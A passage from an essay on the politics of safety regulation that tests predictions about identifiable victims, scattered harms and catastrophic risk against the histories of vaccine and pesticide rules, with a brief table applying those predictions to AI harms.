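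Her objection is more damaging to a second study, in which Tengs and John Graham calculated that moving money from wasteful measures to efficient ones would save 60,200 more lives a year. The EPA had adopted only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in that study. Tengs said that she and Graham had assumed no implementation for just 20 of the 185 measures overall, so they must have treated at least 59 of the 79 unadopted environmental measures as though someone were paying for them. Tengs replied that, according to experts she had consulted, companies might have taken some of these steps without being required to. Heinzerling thought it implausible that companies would volunteer for such expensive controls.

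Heinzerling's argument is stronger. A list that mixes adopted rules with rejected ones can't show what governments overspend on, and the EPA's refusal of the most extravagant measures suggests that officials do consider cost. The list also can't show which dangers have no rule, because it omits risks that nobody proposed to control. The 1987 ranking is better evidence for the predictions because it includes neglected problems and compares them with what the agency did.

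### Rival explanations

The simplest rival theory is that officials follow expert estimates of risk. If they do, the strictest rules should cover the largest dangers that someone can reduce at reasonable cost, whether or not anyone can name a victim. The 1987 ranking is evidence against this theory as an explanation of what gets on an agency's agenda, but the theory explains individual decisions better. In *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save*, published in Resources, the economists George Van Houtven and Maureen Cropper found that the EPA was more likely to choose a standard if it saved more lives and less likely if it cost more, other things being equal. Politics may therefore decide which dangers an agency considers, and expert estimates may decide much of what it does about them.

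If party ideology determines regulation, the same danger should get strict rules under one party and loose ones under another, and rules should change more after elections than after disasters. Places governed by the same party should also treat quite different risks in similar ways. Prediction 3 differs on timing, because it implies that a bad enough event will move both parties. Culpepper and Lee's results suggest that each explanation holds under different conditions, because corporate scandals moved voters of both parties except where the parties had already taken sides.

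Courts can also impose or overturn rules without any change in public opinion. If they are the main cause of regulation, rules should follow lawsuits and the wording of statutes. According to Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994), the EPA used to regulate airborne poisons such as benzene only if they would cause more than one extra cancer death for every 10,000 people exposed. A 1987 court decision forced it to be stricter. In 1991 another court threw out the agency's ban on many asbestos products, partly because the judges disagreed with its weighing of costs and benefits. No disaster prompted either ruling. But judges were applying statutes, and those can reflect earlier public concern. The Clean Air Act, for example, dates from 1970, when public alarm about pollution was at its height, and courts can keep enforcing such a law long after public attention has faded.

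### What three famous cases can test

Vaccines, pesticides and aviation are among the best-documented cases in safety regulation, and each tests different predictions. Vaccines test prediction 4, because a successful vaccine makes its disease rare. Pesticides test prediction 2, because their victims are scattered and their manufacturers are organised. Aviation tests predictions 1 and 3, because crashes are sudden, the victims are identifiable, and investigators usually find the cause. Aviation is also a hard test of prediction 4. If flying became very safe and the public still wanted strict rules, then success does not always erode support.

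Detailed histories are good for checking the order of events, such as whether manufacturers organised before or after the rule, and whether reformers had a bill ready when the disaster happened. A single clear exception can also prove that a prediction is too broad.

Three cases cannot show how often the predictions hold. All three industries ended up with extensive regulation and specialised agencies, so they provide no evidence about dangers that were never regulated. Political scientists also built their theories partly from American stories like these, so some agreement between the theories and the cases is inevitable. How easily people call a danger to mind also varies between countries. *Precautions against What* (Sunstein, 2005) uses this to explain why nations fear different things, so a pattern in American history may not hold elsewhere.

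Prediction 5 has no direct test, because an unprecedented catastrophe has by definition left no records of the kind that exist for common harms such as diseases, poisonings and crashes.

### The predictions applied to AI

The three groups of AI harm differ in victims, causes and delay, so the predictions differ for each.

| AI harm | Relevant predictions | What they imply | What would count against them |
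|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to identifiable people, such as a teenager harmed by a chatbot or a woman in a fake sexual image | 1 and 3, later 4 | Binding rules come first here, soon after publicised cases, and cover the kind of product in those cases | Many named victims over several years without a binding rule, or strict rules before any publicised case |
| Scattered harm, such as biased lending decisions | 2 | Few rules, or duties that companies can accept, such as notices and self-assessment | Strict rules with real penalties, passed over united industry opposition and without a scandal |
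| Catastrophic AI risk | 5 | Promises, reports and voluntary tests, with little binding law unless a committed sponsor appears | Binding limits without a sponsor, or none despite strong and lasting sponsors |

Prediction 4 can't be tested on any of these risks until a rule has reduced a harm for some years. If rules against fake sexual images worked well, the companies' complaints about false removals would gradually become more visible than the images.

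Scattered harms may also become harder to regulate over time, as in Callander's race between officials' learning and the industry's power. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites an older version of this problem, the Collingridge dilemma of 1980, in which society's dependence on a technology makes it hard to regulate. By the time auditors have compared thousands of loan decisions, hundreds of lenders may depend on the program.

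The rival explanations lead to some of the same predictions. Courts also favour identifiable people, because a lawsuit needs a plaintiff, so early rules on chatbots would fit both prediction 1 and the legal account. Anti-discrimination law already gives rejected borrowers a claim, if they can find out what happened to them, so courts might do more about biased lending than prediction 2 implies. If party ideology determined regulation, one party would regulate all three groups and its opponents would regulate none.

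The theories disagree most about catastrophe. Experts who think one is likely would rank it first, and those who think it far-fetched would leave it off the list, so anyone using the expert account has to decide whose estimate counts. Courts can do little before a catastrophe happens. If a government imposed a binding rule on frontier developers before any catastrophe, a supporter of prediction 5 would have to identify who had pushed for the rule and show that they were active before it passed.

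## Vaccines: what happens when the injury is seen and the protection is not?

A vaccine exposes a healthy child to a small, immediate risk to protect against a disease the child might never have caught. If the child falls ill the next day, the parents can point to the date of the shot and blame the product and its manufacturer, but if the child never gets whooping cough, nobody can tell whether the vaccine was the reason. This imbalance should grow as a disease becomes rarer, and if prediction 4 is right, support for the vaccine should then fall.

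### Contaminated products in 1901 and 1955

In 1901 the St. Louis health department made its own diphtheria antitoxin, a treatment extracted from horses' blood. One of the horses developed tetanus, and 13 children died after doctors treated them with serum from its blood. At about the same time, nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after smallpox vaccinations. In July 1902 Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which required makers of vaccines and serums to hold a federal licence, admit inspectors and print an expiry date on each package.

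Larger manufacturers supported the law because a contaminated batch from any maker frightened doctors away from every brand, and because licensing was hardest on small competitors. Few doctors wanted to give up antitoxin, because diphtheria was still a leading killer of children and they could see what the treatment did.

The next disaster came from a manufacturer's mistake. In April 1955 federal officials licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within hours of hearing the trial results, but Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, had failed to kill all the virus in some of its batches. According to *The Cutter Incident, 50 Years Later* (2005), by the vaccine scientist Paul Offit, about 120,000 doses contained live virus. They gave 40,000 children mild polio, permanently paralysed 51 and killed five. The virus then spread to relatives and neighbours, paralysing another 113 people and killing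 five more. The government suspended vaccination for a time, tightened its safety tests and greatly enlarged the laboratory that licensed vaccines.

Demand for the polio vaccine continued after one of the worst accidents in American vaccine history. The country recorded nearly 58,000 polio cases in 1952 and about 5,500 in 1957. Parents who had kept their children away from swimming pools in summer could see the drop from one year to the next.

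The accident also changed the law on liability. In 1958 a jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to pay the injured families, because its vaccine was not what the company had promised. Later plaintiffs could therefore hope to win even against a company that had taken reasonable care.

### Whooping cough and the lawsuits

The whooping-cough vaccine of the time contained whole killed bacteria, and doctors gave it together with the diphtheria and tetanus vaccines in a single injection called DTP. It often caused fever and occasionally seizures. In April 1982 a Washington television station broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, which featured severely disabled children whose parents blamed the injection. Some of these parents and others who had seen the programme founded Dissatisfied Parents Together. Whooping cough had once killed thousands of Americans a year, but few young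 parents in 1982 had seen a case.

According to the Supreme Court's account in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but were filing more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. In late 1984 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to postpone some booster doses because supplies were running short.

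Researchers later found another explanation for some of the worst injuries. Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been attributed to the whooping-cough vaccine, and reported in 2006 that 11 of them had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. This epilepsy usually begins in the first year of life, when babies receive the vaccine. Fourteen patients are too few to settle every claim, but the study shows how easily timing can make a product look responsible for a harm it did not cause. In the 1980s, suspicion of the vaccine was enough to drive most of its manufacturers out of the market.

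### The bargain of 1986

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which moved most injury claims out of the ordinary courts. A family files a claim against the federal health department, and a court official called a special master decides it. The scheme is "no-fault", so the family doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within hours. If a child's injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows otherwise. For any other injury, the family must show that the vaccine probably caused it.

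Families whose claims succeed receive the cost of care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is $250,000. The fund usually covers lawyers' fees even when a claim fails, if the family had reasonable grounds. A tax on each dose pays for this. Since 1997 the rate has been 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents, or $2.25 for the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.

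In return, families gave up some of their right to sue. They must go through the scheme first. They can reject its decision and go to court, but a manufacturer isn't liable there for side effects it could not have avoided. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court read this as ruling out every claim that a company should have designed a safer vaccine. A family could still sue over a badly made batch like Cutter's.

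The act also requires doctors to record batch numbers, give parents written information and report certain injuries to the government. These reports go into the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which began in 1990 and accepts reports from anyone. A report shows only that an illness followed a vaccination, so the database can reveal a possible problem but can't establish its cause.

In Wilson's terms, the dispute over liability was interest-group politics, because every dollar a family won in court came from one of a handful of companies. Legislators ended the dispute with a tax that costs each vaccinated person a few dollars. This was client politics, because injured families and manufacturers both gained, while the people who paid were too numerous to organise and had little reason to notice. The payers also benefited, because without the act they might have had no vaccine to buy.

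By the mid-2020s the scheme had paid out more than $5 billion and compensated roughly one person for every million doses distributed. The bargain kept manufacturers in business but lost the parents' support. In 1995 the health department removed lasting seizure disorders after DTP from the table, so more families had to prove their cases. The parents' group, by then called the National Vaccine Information Center, became one of the country's best-known critics of vaccination. Parents whose children died of meningitis or flu have also founded groups, but the far larger number whose children were protected have no reason to look for one another.

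### Withdrawing the rotavirus vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. RotaShield, the first vaccine against it in the United States, went on sale in 1998. By July 1999, the US system for reporting suspected vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The CDC told doctors to stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Murphy and colleagues (2001) later estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, and other experts settled on a figure nearer one in 10,000.

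The table applies that rate to a year's births. It assumes that the vaccine prevents 80% of rotavirus deaths in the United States and 50% in poorer countries, where oral vaccines tend to work less well. For poorer countries, it also assumes the worst case, that every child with the obstruction dies.

| | United States | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Births a year | 4 million | 120 million |
| Extra bowel obstructions | 400 | 12,000 |
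| Deaths from them | About 2, if one in 200 dies | 12,000, if all die |
| Rotavirus deaths a year without a vaccine | 20 to 60 | About 500,000 |
| Rotavirus deaths the vaccine would prevent | 16 to 48 | 250,000 |

Even in the United States, the vaccine would probably have prevented more deaths than it caused, along with tens of thousands of hospital stays. But American doctors could treat almost every child with rotavirus, and officials were reluctant to cause 400 emergencies a year in healthy babies. In poorer countries, the vaccine would have prevented about 20 deaths for each one it caused, even on the worst assumption. But health ministries there were unwilling to use a product that Americans had withdrawn as unsafe.

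The figure of 250,000 is an upper limit, because researchers had little evidence of how well RotaShield worked in Africa or South Asia, and new vaccines often took decades to reach the poorest children. If one child in ten had received it, the vaccine would have prevented about 25,000 deaths a year.

The withdrawal also made the next vaccines slower and more expensive to develop. In RotaShield's trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed the obstruction, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo, a difference that could easily have been chance. Ruling out a risk of one in 10,000 takes a much larger trial, which has to vaccinate about 30,000 infants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one extra case at that rate, and needs a placebo group of similar size. RotaShield's two successors, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each went through a trial of more than 60,000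 infants, and both sets of results appeared in January 2006. The World Health Organization recommended rotavirus vaccination for all countries in 2009, ten years after the withdrawal.

Later monitoring found that the new vaccines also cause the obstruction, in one in 20,000 to one in 100,000 American infants. The CDC continued to recommend them, so officials will accept a known injury if it is rare enough. By then they could also show that yearly hospital stays had fallen by tens of thousands.

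### What scares and outbreaks do to uptake

Defenders of the 1999 decision argue that acting quickly protected trust in other vaccines. Some evidence suggests that distrust of one vaccine spreads to others. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between MMR and autism in a paper that *The Lancet* later retracted. *Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth, 2011) found that MMR uptake fell fastest among more educated British parents, who also became less likely to accept vaccines that nobody had questioned.

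Countries have reacted very differently to similar scares. After British doctors described 36 children with brain disorders following DTP vaccination in 1974, uptake in Britain fell from about 80% to about 30%, and whooping cough epidemics of more than 100,000 cases followed. In Japan, two deaths after vaccination cut uptake from about 80% to 10%, and in 1979 whooping cough killed 41 people there. Gangarosa and colleagues (1998) compared such countries with others that had kept uptake high, including Hungary, Poland and the United States, and found that whooping cough was 10 to 100 times more common where campaigns against the vaccine had disrupted vaccination.

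American uptake held up in the 1980s despite the television programme and the lawsuits. One likely reason is that every state required vaccination for school entry, so parents who were uneasy but not strongly opposed had their children vaccinated anyway.

Outbreaks increase vaccine uptake. The economist Emily Oster compared American counties over time in *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?* (2018) and found that fewer children started school unvaccinated after a whooping-cough outbreak. The outbreaks gave parents little information about future risk, so she interpreted the response as shortsighted. Voters respond similarly when they support flood defences after a flood.

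Describing a disease to parents does not have the same effect as an outbreak nearby. Nyhan and colleagues (2014) gave 1,759 American parents one of several messages about MMR, including photographs of sick children and a mother's story of a baby who nearly died of measles. None of the messages made parents more willing to vaccinate. The photographs increased belief that vaccines cause autism, and the story increased belief that they have serious side effects. In a smaller experiment by Horne and colleagues (2015), information about the diseases did improve attitudes toward vaccination, so it remains unclear whether such messages work.

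An outbreak can lead to a new rule, as one did in California. Measles spread from Disneyland in late 2014, and within months the state abolished personal-belief exemptions from school vaccine requirements. Richard Pan, a paediatrician in the state senate, was the bill's main sponsor. Its supporters included the family of Rhett Krawitt, a boy recovering from leukaemia who could not be vaccinated and depended on his classmates' immunity. People protected this way are usually anonymous, but Rhett was publicly known. The share of kindergartners with all required vaccines rose from 92.8% to 95.6% in one year.

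### Remaking the schedule, 2025 and 2026

The CDC recommends vaccines for children after consulting the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts. These recommendations influence insurance coverage, state school requirements and what doctors do. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime campaigner against vaccines, became health secretary. He dismissed all 17 members of the committee and replaced them with a group that included vaccine critics, which delighted activists in the "medical freedom" movement, Newsday reported. The new committee voted to end the long-standing advice that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026).

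In January 2026 the CDC went further without consulting the committee. It cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11, according to Mosbergen's *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (2026). The rotavirus vaccine was among those it dropped for most children. Officials had pointed to countries with shorter schedules, such as Denmark. Anders Hviid, of Denmark's public-health institute, objected that the two countries are very different, as quoted in Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks*. Comparison with other countries revealed the thalidomide harm that Frances Kelsey had prevented, but such comparisons can mislead when the countries differ in ways that affect the result.

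The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and in March Judge Brian Murphy blocked the shorter schedule and Kennedy's 13 appointees, according to Arab News' *US judge upends Kennedy's overhaul of childhood vaccine policies*. The government's lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". In August President Trump signed an order calling for similar cuts, separate injections for measles, mumps and rubella, and lawsuits against states that refuse religious or medical exemptions. Legal scholars told Mosbergen that the order could not change the schedule by itself, and in mid-August the schedule was still the one from July 2025.

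At the appeal hearing on 6 October, one judge said he could not tell what authority Murphy's order rested on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*), so the appointments may yet be restored. The government's lawyer argued that the ruling was keeping the committee from meeting at all (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The delay can also do harm that is hard to see. The FDA had recently approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults (Stobbe, 2026, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*), but without advice from the CDC, some people who would benefit may never hear of it.

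In this dispute, the activists spoke for people who believed that vaccines had harmed them or their children, but nobody could speak as a child who would have caught hepatitis without the vaccine. Doctors' organisations went to court in those children's place. They won the first round by arguing that officials had skipped required procedures, without needing to rouse the public.

### Measles returns

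Measles killed 400 to 500 Americans a year before the vaccine arrived in 1963, according to CDC (2026). The United States declared the disease eliminated in 2000, meaning that it no longer spread continuously there. There were 285 cases in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports 6,943 cases in 2026 by 3 December. The CDC had counted 12 deaths, and state health departments at least 15. In November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's elimination status.

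The fall in vaccination behind this looks small. In the 2019–2020 school year, 95.2% of kindergartners had both MMR doses, and six years later 92.4% did. But the unprotected share rose from 4.8% to 7.6%, an increase of more than half. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. Take the lowest figure, 12, and a vaccine that is 97% effective. If everyone were vaccinated at the earlier rate, each case would cause

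*12 × (1 − 0.952 × 0.97) ≈ 0.92*

further cases, and an outbreak would die out. At the later rate, each case would cause about 1.24, and the outbreak would grow. Real outbreaks depend on local clusters of unvaccinated people, so the national average is only a rough guide. The calculation does explain why protection can weaken for years with little to see and then fail quickly.

Josh Michaud of the health-policy organisation KFF lists several causes in *Measles Elimination Status* (2026), including cuts to public-health budgets, falling trust in health authorities and mixed messages from federal officials. During the 2019 outbreak in New York, President Trump said that "vaccinations are so important". In January 2026 the CDC's deputy director called measles outbreaks "just the cost of doing business". The CDC's message changed again after Erica Schwartz became director that summer and described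 the MMR vaccine as "absolutely safe".

### Forgetting or partisanship?

Kindergarten measles vaccination coverage held steady for two decades after the disease was eliminated. Michaud's figures put it at 94.7% in 2011 and 95.2% in 2019–2020. It declined during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, when vaccination became a party issue. If forgetting measles were the main cause, coverage should have fallen gradually after the disease disappeared.

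Opinion polls suggest that both forces were at work. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought the government should require childhood vaccination fell from 81% in 1991 to 62% in 2019, and then to 51% in 2024. The first decline took 28 years, roughly as prediction 4 implies, although the 1991 figure came during a measles epidemic and may have been unusually high. The second took five years and occurred almost entirely among Republicans and people who lean Republican. Democrats' views hardly changed, although they had forgotten measles just as thoroughly.

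Evidence from other countries also counts against prediction 4. Sweden and Portugal have for years given at least 95% of young children a first measles vaccination without requiring it, although few parents there have seen the disease. Canada lost its measles elimination status in November 2025 (PAHO, 2025) and had no health minister like Kennedy, so American politics cannot be the whole explanation either. Fading memory of a disease seems to leave its vaccine vulnerable to a scare or a partisan dispute, but some countries have avoided both or recovered from them.

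Prediction 1 does better. The laws of 1902 and 1986 both followed cases involving named children and an identifiable product. The 1986 law protected companies as well as families, but the prediction does not cover whom a rule will favour. Its main difficulty is school vaccination requirements, which affect more families than any other vaccine rule. States adopted or tightened them in the 1960s and 1970s, largely at the urging of health officials, to protect children nobody could name, and the requirements bind parents rather than a guilty firm.

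The case also fits prediction 3, that rules address the last event. Regulators tightened tests for live virus after Cutter, and companies ran trials large enough to find bowel obstructions after RotaShield. The case does not really test predictions 2 and 5, because most recognised vaccine injuries appear soon after vaccination and governments had long experience of the diseases.

Prediction 4 also implies that support should recover when a disease returns. In New York in 2019, officials ordered vaccinations, fined parents who refused and barred unvaccinated children from schools. Doctors and clinics in the affected areas gave about 60,000 doses of MMR within months. Michaud found little evidence that Texas, New Mexico or South Carolina took similar measures in 2025. Nationally, children who started kindergarten in autumn 2025, during the worst measles year in more than three decades, had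 slightly lower vaccination coverage than those who started the year before. Figures for children who started in 2026, when there were three times as many cases, will be a stronger test.

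## Pesticides: what happens when the harm is slow and scattered?

A child's bad reaction to a vaccine usually appears within days, whereas pesticide residues may cause harm over decades, as a few extra cancers among millions of people. Chemical companies and farmers have been organised for more than a century. If prediction 2 is right, American pesticide rules should be acceptable to both groups.

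### Laws that makers and farmers wanted

The first federal pesticide law, the Insecticide Act of 1910, protected buyers from bad products. Some brands were too weak to kill insects, and others were strong enough to injure crops. *Pesticide Problems, Part I* (Hockenberry, Endres and Coppess, 2026) shows that manufacturers, growers and entomologists all supported the bill. Manufacturers feared that one bad brand would damage the whole trade, and that complying with different state laws would be expensive. When congressmen asked whether the chemicals hurt birds, the bill's chief advocate dismissed the idea.

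The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) replaced it in 1947. The new law required companies to register every product with the Department of Agriculture and label it with directions and warnings. It was the first federal pesticide law to recognise a danger to people, but the department that enforced it existed mainly to help farmers. Until 1964, a company could register a product "under protest" and sell it even after the department had refused it. The health group EHHI counts more than 50,000 product registrations by 1960.

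Pesticide policy was client politics. Makers and farmers gained a reliable market, while the harms fell on people who ate the food or lived near the fields and seldom knew they were exposed. *Pesticides and politics* (Bosso, 1987), the main history of the subject, describes how the farm committees of Congress, the Department of Agriculture and the chemical industry ran policy largely among themselves. They lost one early fight in 1958, when Congress passed the Delaney clause, which barred food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. Bosso calls it the only pesticide-related law to pass over farm interests' objections until the mid-1960s.

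### How *Silent Spring* made the damage visible

*Silent Spring*, published in 1962 by the marine biologist Rachel Carson, opens with an imaginary town where no birds sing. It then turns to real places, such as a Michigan campus where robins died after crews sprayed the elms with the insecticide DDT. Bird deaths made a scattered harm easier to notice and to blame on someone. Anyone could see the bodies, the deaths came soon after the spraying, and people could compare the birds with those of the previous spring. There was often an official to blame, because the government was spraying whole districts against gypsy moths and fire ants. Carson had much less evidence for her warnings about human cancer.

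President Kennedy asked his science advisers to investigate, and their report echoed Rachel Carson's concerns. When she testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 1963, its chairman greeted her as "the lady who started all this". She told the senators that chemicals "do have a place", but critics mostly ignored the qualification. The agronomist Norman Borlaug called her book "half-science, half-fiction". Jamie Whitten, who controlled the Agriculture Department's budget in the House, wrote a book in defence of pesticides.

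Carson was a policy entrepreneur only in the sense that she raised the problem. She had no bill ready, and she died in 1964. Others supplied the remedy. Scientists and lawyers founded the Environmental Defense Fund in 1967 and took DDT to court. In 1969 a government commission's report led the Nixon administration to announce a two-year phase-out of DDT uses that left residues on food. The next year Nixon created the EPA and moved pesticide regulation there from the Agriculture Department. A court then ordered the EPA to begin cancelling DDT's registrations.

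William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first head, cancelled nearly all uses of DDT in June 1972, overruling a hearing examiner who had recommended keeping the main ones. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) lists the exceptions: public health, quarantine, a few minor crops and exports.

By 1972 the industry had much less DDT use left to defend, so the ban was not simply a case of a book defeating an industry. American use had fallen from 80 million pounds in 1959 to 13 million in 1971, according to *This Day in History*. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* lists insect resistance and better alternatives first among the reasons for the decline, ahead of public concern and government restrictions. A history of the agency reproduced in timpanogos.blog's *Early history of EPA* (2015) says the ban gave Ruckelshaus the activist image he wanted "without prohibitive political cost".

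The results were unusually easy to measure. EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975) cites studies showing that Americans' dietary intake of DDT fell by 86% between 1970 and 1973, and the amount in their body fat by about a quarter between 1971 and 1973. Bald eagles, whose eggshells DDT had thinned, recovered from about 400 known nesting pairs in the lower 48 states in 1963 to nearly 10,000 by 2007, though laws against shooting them and destroying their habitat also helped. Nobody can count the human illnesses the ban prevented, if there were any.

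### What producers kept in 1972

Four months after Ruckelshaus's order, Congress rewrote FIFRA. The new law let the EPA cancel a product that caused "unreasonable adverse effects" and restrict the most hazardous products to trained applicators. But to decide what was "unreasonable", the agency had to weigh a pesticide's dangers against its benefits to farming.

The farm committees wrote most of the final bill. *Pesticide Problems, Part 2* (Hockenberry, Coppess and Endres, 2026), drawing on Bosso, describes how the Senate Commerce Committee, which was more sympathetic to environmentalists, held up the bill for two months and then lost most of its changes in the final negotiations. The law still regulated pesticides mainly through their labels. It became illegal to use a pesticide in a way its label didn't allow, a rule the industry's trade association had also wanted. Hockenberry and colleagues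 argue that this rule shifted the blame for accidents from the manufacturer to the farmer.

Producers also kept a financial guarantee. If the EPA suspended and cancelled a pesticide, it had to reimburse whoever held stocks of it, up to what the product had cost them, and dispose of certain stocks at public expense, as EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* explains. If, for example, manufacturers, dealers and farmers held $60 million of a dangerous product and the agency had $50 million a year to spend on pesticides, a ban would cost more than the whole programme. The most widely used chemicals would be the most expensive to ban. Because taxpayers covered the industry's losses, the agency had a reason to leave old products alone. In 1988 Congress ended most of these payments to manufacturers, though the current statute, as published by govinfo, still entitles some holders to compensation.

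The industry soon regained influence in other areas. After what *FIFRA Amendment* (1976) calls a "bitter conflict" between conservationists and farming interests, Congress in 1975 required the EPA to consult the Agriculture Department and consider the effect on farm prices before cancelling a pesticide. Thousands of older products stayed on sale while the agency waited for modern safety tests. According to the AbeBooks description of Bosso's book, pesticide policy was "in limbo" by the mid-1980s, with neither side strong enough to change it.

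### Alar

Alar was a growth regulator that kept apples on the tree longer and made them redder and firmer. When processors heated the apples for juice or sauce, some of it turned into UDMH, a chemical that had caused tumours in mice. On 26 February 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* told a huge audience that Alar was a serious cancer risk, especially for children. The programme's main source was a report by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), whose publicist had carefully planned the launch.

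The NRDC estimated that exposure before the age of six would give cancer to about 240 of every million preschool children, or about 5,300 of the roughly 22 million children of that age. The EPA estimated the risk from a whole lifetime of exposure at 45 in a million. Much of the gap came from the NRDC's use of older animal studies, which the EPA's scientific advisers had found inadequate in 1985.

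Shoppers reacted before regulators ruled. School districts in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago stopped serving apples, prices fell, and growers in Washington State estimated their losses at more than $100 million. Uniroyal, the manufacturer, stopped selling Alar for food crops in the United States that June. The EPA had announced before the broadcast that it intended to cancel Alar's food uses, but it did not do so until 7 November.

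Kuran and Sunstein treat the episode as an availability cascade that led to a costly mistake. Critics also point out that the mice received enormous doses. Defenders reply that the EPA classed the chemical as a probable human carcinogen, and that a court later dismissed the growers' lawsuit against CBS because they could not show the broadcast was false.

Both sides have a case, because a risk that is small for each child can still add up across a population. A risk of 45 in a million was no reason for a parent to pour away the apple juice. But if that estimate was right, about 180 of the four million children born each year would eventually have developed cancer from Alar, hidden among more than a million who would develop it anyway. The EPA meant its estimates as upper limits, so the true number may have been much lower, even zero. Still, the benefit of Alar was a redder apple, so withdrawing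 it was defensible, even though the panic over apples was not.

### The bargain of 1996

Alar also drew attention to a contradiction in the law. The Delaney clause allowed no cancer risk from residues that became concentrated in processed food, but the EPA could weigh risks against benefits for residues on raw food. The EPA might therefore have to refuse a new pesticide with a cancer risk of one in ten million because traces collected in tomato paste, and leave farmers using an older one that was a hundred times more dangerous or that poisoned the nervous system, a harm the clause did not cover. The National Academy of Sciences named this the "Delaney paradox" in 1987. The EPA tried to ignore negligible risks, but in 1992 a federal court ruled that the clause allowed no such exception, and the agency faced having to ban dozens of uses.

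The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 replaced zero tolerance for pesticides with one standard for raw and processed food: "a reasonable certainty" that "no harm" will result, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Law*. Regulators normally take the highest dose that does not harm laboratory animals and divide it by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, then by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. To protect children, the act calls for a third division by ten, unless reliable data show that children are safe without it. If the highest harmless dose in rats is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, the third division lowers the daily limit for a 15-kilogram child from 0.15 milligrams to 0.015.

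The House passed the bill 417 to 0. Farmers and manufacturers escaped the court ruling that threatened products they relied on. Campaigners gave up a clause that covered only cancer. In return, they got a standard based on health alone for nearly all residues, the children's factor, and a review of every existing limit within ten years. Legislators from both parties got to vote for children's health three months before an election. The two sides could agree without settling how dangerous pesticides were, because each expected to do worse under the existing law.

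### The people in the fields

A scare about pesticide residues in food reaches every household with children, because everyone eats. Farm workers are exposed to the same chemicals in far larger amounts. For years the EPA estimated that doctors diagnosed 10,000 to 20,000 pesticide poisonings among them each year. That is up to one case for every hundred of the roughly two million workers, and it leaves out those who never saw a doctor. Yet the 1996 law requires the agency to add up a person's exposure from food, water and the home, but not from work.

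Prediction 1 fits pesticides badly. When a worker collapses in a sprayed field, the victim, the cause and the employer are easy to identify. But many farm workers are poor, move with the harvest and lack legal immigration status, and federal labour law has never protected their right to form a union. The Center for Public Integrity's *Unreasonable Risk* accuses federal agencies of failing farmers and workers as well as consumers.

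Some workers did win quick action. In 1977 men at a Californian factory that made the soil fumigant DBCP realised that several of them could not father children. Their union helped arrange tests, which found very low sperm counts, and within months the government set an emergency limit on workplace exposure and suspended many uses on crops. The men worked in one building, knew one another and had a union. Being identifiable helps victims who can act together, a pattern that fits Cameron's classification better than Wilson's.

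Protecting the public sometimes moved the danger onto workers. DDT lasts for years in soil and fat but seldom poisons the person spraying it. Many of the chemicals that replaced it break down quickly but are far more toxic to handle. Ruckelshaus knew this and delayed his ban by six months, partly so that officials could teach farmers to use the substitutes safely.

### Did restricting DDT cost lives?

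DDT kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and since the 1990s critics have blamed Carson and the American ban for millions of deaths in poor countries. One of them, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, ran a website called *Rachel Was Wrong*. If the critics are right, the lives DDT could have saved are among the largest benefits ever lost to a safety rule.

The ban itself can't be blamed for that. It covered use in the United States, where malaria had already disappeared, and exempted public health uses and exports. In 1969 the United States exported 67% of the DDT it produced, and the EPA notes that American and United Nations agencies bought large quantities for malaria control. Malaria was also returning before the ban. Sri Lanka cut its cases from nearly three million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, stopped most spraying, and had about half a million cases in 1969. Mosquitoes were becoming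 resistant, partly because farmers sprayed so much DDT on crops, and donors had lost interest in paying for campaigns that never seemed to end.

A narrower version of the charge has better support. South Africa replaced DDT with another class of insecticide in 1996, under environmental pressure. A mosquito resistant to the replacement returned, and malaria rose from fewer than 10,000 cases in 1995 to about 64,000 in 2000. The government brought DDT back, along with better drugs, and cases fell sharply. Some donors were also reluctant to pay for DDT until the World Health Organization clearly endorsed indoor spraying in 2006.

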